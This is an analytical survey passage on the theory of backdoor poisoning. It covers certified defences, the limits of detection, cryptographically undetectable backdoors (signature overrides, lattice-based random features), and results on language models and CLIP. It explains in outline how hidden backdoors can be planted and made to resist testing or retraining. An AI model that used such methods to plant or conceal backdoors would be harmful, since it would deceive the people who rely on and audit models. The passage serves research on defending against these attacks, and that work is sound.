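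Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, assume an attacker who replaces training examples but doesn't add or delete any, which fits a split-view attacker well. The defender sets four limits: how many examples the attacker replaces, how far each picture may change, how far each label may change, and how far the attacker may alter the picture shown to the finished model. The method repeatedly draws a random sample of the training data, adds random noise and trains a model, then averages the models' predictions. If the sampling and noise make the poisoned and clean datasets similar enough, and the winning class is far enough ahead, an attacker within those limits can't change the prediction.

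Limiting how far each picture may change suits poisons like Nightshade's, which alter pictures only slightly. It gives little extra protection if the attacker replaces a picture of a banana with one of a bus, because the two differ almost everywhere. Rose and Oprea's framework still covers such replacements, but only the limit on how many pictures are replaced helps, as in older methods that take a vote among models trained on random samples.

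Another refinement changes how the tolerated poisons are counted. Levine and Feizi let the attacker use the whole allowance afresh against each test picture, although poisons chosen to spoil one picture may do nothing to the next. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) gives a certificate for a group of inputs under one shared allowance, and so can guarantee that more of the group stays correct. (The paper applies it to text, by treating each next word as a vote.)

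All the DPA guarantees depend on one poison affecting a limited number of parts. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to networks of linked items and states the general condition that the part an item goes into must not depend on any other item. Curation can break this rule, for example if software removes near-duplicates before the split. One planted picture could then cause the software to discard several genuine ones that would have gone into different parts, and the defender would have to count those removals as changes too.

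There seems to be no published certificate for a CLIP model trained on web data.

### Triggers and ordinary features

DPA is designed to make poison harmless without finding it. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that defenders cannot find poison by examining the data unless they make assumptions about what clean data or the attack looks like.

Researchers added computer-generated hats to some of ImageNet's cat pictures without changing the labels. A model trained on the result tended to classify other animals and objects as cats when they had hats on. The hat is a trigger by any reasonable definition, but an ordinary dataset could plausibly include some cats wearing hats, so someone who sees only the finished dataset can't tell whether an attacker put them there.

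Attackers may not have to alter the training data, because ordinary features in it can already act as backdoor triggers. Models trained on ImageNet learn to classify an image as "tennis ball" from a small ball in a corner, and models trained on CIFAR-10 classify many things as deer if the image contains a pair of antlers. The birthday cakes in Conceptual Captions are a similar example from web data.

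Khaddaj and colleagues argue for this and support it with demonstrations, but they don't state it as a formal theorem. It seems right, because "poisoned" describes how a picture got into the dataset, and two identical datasets can have different histories. Records of origin or a hash from before the change could distinguish them, but analysing the pixels and labels alone could not.

Every detector must therefore assume something about the attack, and an attacker can use that assumption to work out what to avoid. Neural Cleanse, for example, assumes that the trigger is small.

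Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different one, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define strength by asking how much one more example helps. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average performance on pictures with a certain feature when exactly $k$ of its training pictures have that feature. The strength is

$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

Adding one picture of grass to a large dataset hardly helps a model with other pictures of grass, so grass is a weak feature. Adding one poisoned image with a red square helps a lot with other images that contain the square, at least until the model has fully learned the backdoor. An attacker can't easily avoid this strong effect, because a trigger that has little effect on the model isn't much use.

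Under two assumptions, the set of poisoned pictures is provably the only solution to a certain optimisation problem. The first is that the trigger is stronger, by a large enough margin, than every other feature that appears in the same number of pictures. The second is that the result of training on any subset can be predicted by adding or subtracting a fixed amount for each picture in it.

Solving the problem exactly is too slow, so the software searches for good approximate solutions, to which the proof doesn't apply. In eight backdoor experiments on CIFAR-10, removing the highest-scoring pictures (usually a tenth of the data) still raised accuracy on triggered test pictures to between 83% and 85%, from as low as 11% without a defence. Estimating the effect of each picture required training 100,000 models per experiment, which rules out the method for a dataset the size of LAION-400M.

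The assumption failed in one of the experiments. With 5% of the images poisoned, models trained on random halves of the data had already learned the backdoor completely, so adding one more poisoned image made no difference and the trigger's measured strength was about zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of half fixed this, but a defender wouldn't normally know there was a problem.

### Filtering and robust learning

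In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) study a simpler setting in which they can prove more. There are two classes, say "bus" and "banana", and a correct rule for telling them apart. The attacker takes images of buses, adds a patch that doesn't change their true class, labels them "banana" and puts them in the training set. The learner chooses a model that fits every training example.

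Whether the attack can succeed depends on what Manoj and Blum call memorisation capacity, the number of separate groups of unrealistic pictures that a model could label arbitrarily while still labelling every realistic picture correctly. Suppose the top-left pixel is black in every real photograph. A model can then give any label to pictures with a white pixel there without making a mistake on real photographs, and an attacker can exploit this. A backdoor attack of this kind can succeed if, and only if, this capacity is at least one for the patches available to the attacker.

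For a linear classifier, if the pictures have $d$ pixel values but real ones vary in only $s$ independent ways, the capacity is at least $d-s$, and the attacker can plant a separate backdoor in each unused direction. The capacity can be zero when real data fills a region with no gaps. Large neural networks can memorise even random labels, so they presumably have plenty of spare capacity.

The number of poisoned examples that is sufficient under the theorem grows with the complexity of the model and the success rate the attacker wants, but not with the amount of clean data. This partly agrees with the finding that 250 documents could backdoor language models of very different sizes. However, the theorem's number would be at least in the millions for a modern network, and the theorem assumes a learner that fits every poisoned example exactly.

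Manoj and Blum also prove that a defender who knows all the patches the attacker might use can always avoid the backdoor, given enough clean data. The defender trains a model to give the right label to every picture under every possible patch. Clean pictures of buses are therefore labelled "bus" even with the patch added, while the poisoned pictures label patched buses "banana". If there are many poisoned pictures, the model can't fit both labels and its error stays high, which reveals the attack. If there are few, the clean pictures outweigh them and the model learns to ignore the patch.

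Their last two theorems show that a method for either of two tasks can be turned into a method for the other. One task is filtering, which means removing enough poison for this kind of training to work. The other is learning a model that resists backdoors directly from the poisoned data. Given a filter, the defender can train on the data that remains. In the other direction, a model that ignores patches will classify a patched bus as a bus, so the defender can spot and delete a patched bus labeled "banana". The first theorem allows up to a third of the data to be poisoned, and the second up to a sixth.

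Huang and colleagues cite this equivalence as holding under mild assumptions, but it requires the defender to know every patch an attacker might use. That is not a mild assumption for web images, where a trigger can be a hat, a colour filter or a slight warp. The result also concerns how much data the tasks need, and it extends to computing time only if the defender can train against all the patches efficiently.

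Manoj and Blum prove that a defender can detect backdoors. Their result is compatible with that of Khaddaj and colleagues because they give the defender the knowledge that Khaddaj and colleagues say is necessary. The defender knows the possible patches and knows that none of them changes the correct label, and the poisons have false labels. The cats in hats don't meet the condition on false labels, because they really are cats. Under the equivalence theorem, filtering and robust learning are either both possible or both impossible, so both could fail for a trigger like the hat.

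### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that a dishonest company training a model for a customer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, if certain problems in cryptography are as hard as experts believe. An efficient test is one whose running time stays manageable as the model grows. The paper gives two ways to construct such a backdoor.

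The first works with any classifier and uses digital signatures. The company adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid signature on the rest and, if so, overrides the model's answer. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so a customer could test the model for years without finding an input that triggers the override. Seeing other people's triggered inputs doesn't help the customer find new ones. But a customer who examines the network's structure might notice the extra component.

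The second construction hides even from a customer who has all the model's weights and the training data. It works for a simple type of two-class network, which computes

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

An honest trainer draws the numbers in each $g_i$ at random and trains only the weights $w_i$. The dishonest trainer draws them from a distribution that looks random but has a regular pattern along one secret direction. Adding a small secret vector to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of every term and therefore the answer. Telling the two distributions apart without the secret is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) used in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

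The trainer in this construction follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers. A proof that the model came from the documented training set wouldn't expose this. Requiring the trainer to commit to the random numbers in advance wouldn't help either, since the trainer could commit to bad ones. The customer would have to supply the numbers or generate them jointly with the trainer.

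Anyone who sees an input before and after the trigger is added can obtain this second backdoor's key by subtracting one from the other. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether one backdoor can combine the strengths of both constructions. They do prove that a trainer can rewrite any network so that further training by the usual method leaves it unchanged, which would defeat attempts to remove a backdoor by retraining on clean data.

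Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the result to a large class of deep networks. Their backdoored models are statistically so close to models without a backdoor that nobody could reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. Someone with the key can find very different inputs for which the network gives unusually similar outputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can do so efficiently.

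### Could a web poisoner do the same?

The attacker in these theorems controls training, so the theorems don't directly cover an outsider who alters images on the web. Someone who buys an expired domain, for example, can't choose the random numbers used in training or add components to the network.

To extend the result to data poisoning, someone would have to show that an outsider can publish images that cause ordinary training to produce a working backdoor that no efficient test can detect. The attacker would not control the random numbers used in training, and the images would have to pass for ordinary ones because the trainer can inspect them. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that poisoning can achieve this, since spectral signatures can often detect the traces it leaves. This is only a suggestion, and later attacks have evaded spectral signatures.

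Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves part of the claim that a poisoner cannot install a secret rule for recognising triggers that defenders could never work out. If training on the attacker's labelled examples teaches a model the rule, a defender with equally many examples, correctly marked as triggers or not, can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, as a rule based on digital signatures would be, the model can't learn it either and the backdoor won't work.

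Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attacker's and defender's success rose together. With a secret believed to be hard to learn, both did no better than chance.

The proof requires that the secret rule affect training only through the labels. It doesn't cover poisons that the attacker optimises against a secret key, and it may not cover clean-label poisons. It concerns reconstructing a rule from known triggers, so it doesn't help a defender who has never seen a trigger, and it doesn't establish whether a test could detect a backdoor in a model. Planting an undetectable backdoor through web images has therefore been neither proved possible nor ruled out.

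### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to stop it from working. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the answers. If the trigger changes the input much less than the noise does, the averaged answer must be nearly the same with or without the trigger, however the attacker built the model. The averaged model stays accurate only if the correct answer changes smoothly as the input changes. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can choose a larger trigger, and adding more noise to compensate eventually makes the answers on clean images less accurate.

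Two years later, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, proved that for some problems a defender can reduce or remove the effect of a model's backdoor using only the model's answers to queries. The idea comes from random self-reducibility, which means that the answer to one question can be worked out from the answers to random ones.

Suppose the correct answers follow a linear rule $f$, so that

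$$f(x)=f(x+r)-f(r)$$

for any $r$. To get the answer for a suspicious input $x$, the defender picks $r$ at random and asks the model about $x+r$ and $r$ instead. With the right kind of arithmetic, each of these is a completely random input by itself, so a trigger hidden in $x$ never reaches the model. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the combined answer is wrong at most 2% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer reduces the error further.

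The method relies on a known structure in the correct answers, which an attacker can't change. The correct answers for photographs have no known structure of this kind. Nobody can use a model's answers about two pictures of random noise to work out whether another picture shows a bus, so the theorem gives no direct way to clean a CLIP model.

### When a defender can win

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano and colleagues describe the contest between attacker and defender as a game. The attacker starts with an ordinary function and receives a randomly chosen input, the trigger. The attacker must change the function's answer on the trigger but almost nowhere else. The defender then receives a function and an input, and must decide whether the input is a trigger.

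The defender has a chance of detecting the backdoor because the trigger is chosen at random. The defender can run the suspect function on many random inputs, train a new model on the outputs, and compare the two on the input in question. The random inputs are unlikely to include the trigger, so the new model will probably give the original function's output there, and a difference between the two outputs reveals the backdoor. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could pick an input that the new model was bound to get wrong.

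This defence works whenever the defender can learn functions of that type from examples. Christiano and colleagues prove that defence is exactly as hard as learning if computing power is unlimited. When computing power is limited, defence is sometimes possible even for functions that can't be learned. But it is impossible for types of function rich enough to support obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that nobody can work out how it operates. An attacker can then hide the changed answer inside code that the defender can run but not understand.

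Large neural networks can in principle compute such obfuscated programs, so no efficient defence can work for every network that someone could build. Networks produced by ordinary training may be much easier to defend, and the theorem doesn't address them separately. Kaneko points out that the attacker in this game chooses the finished function directly, which someone who only poisons data never does.
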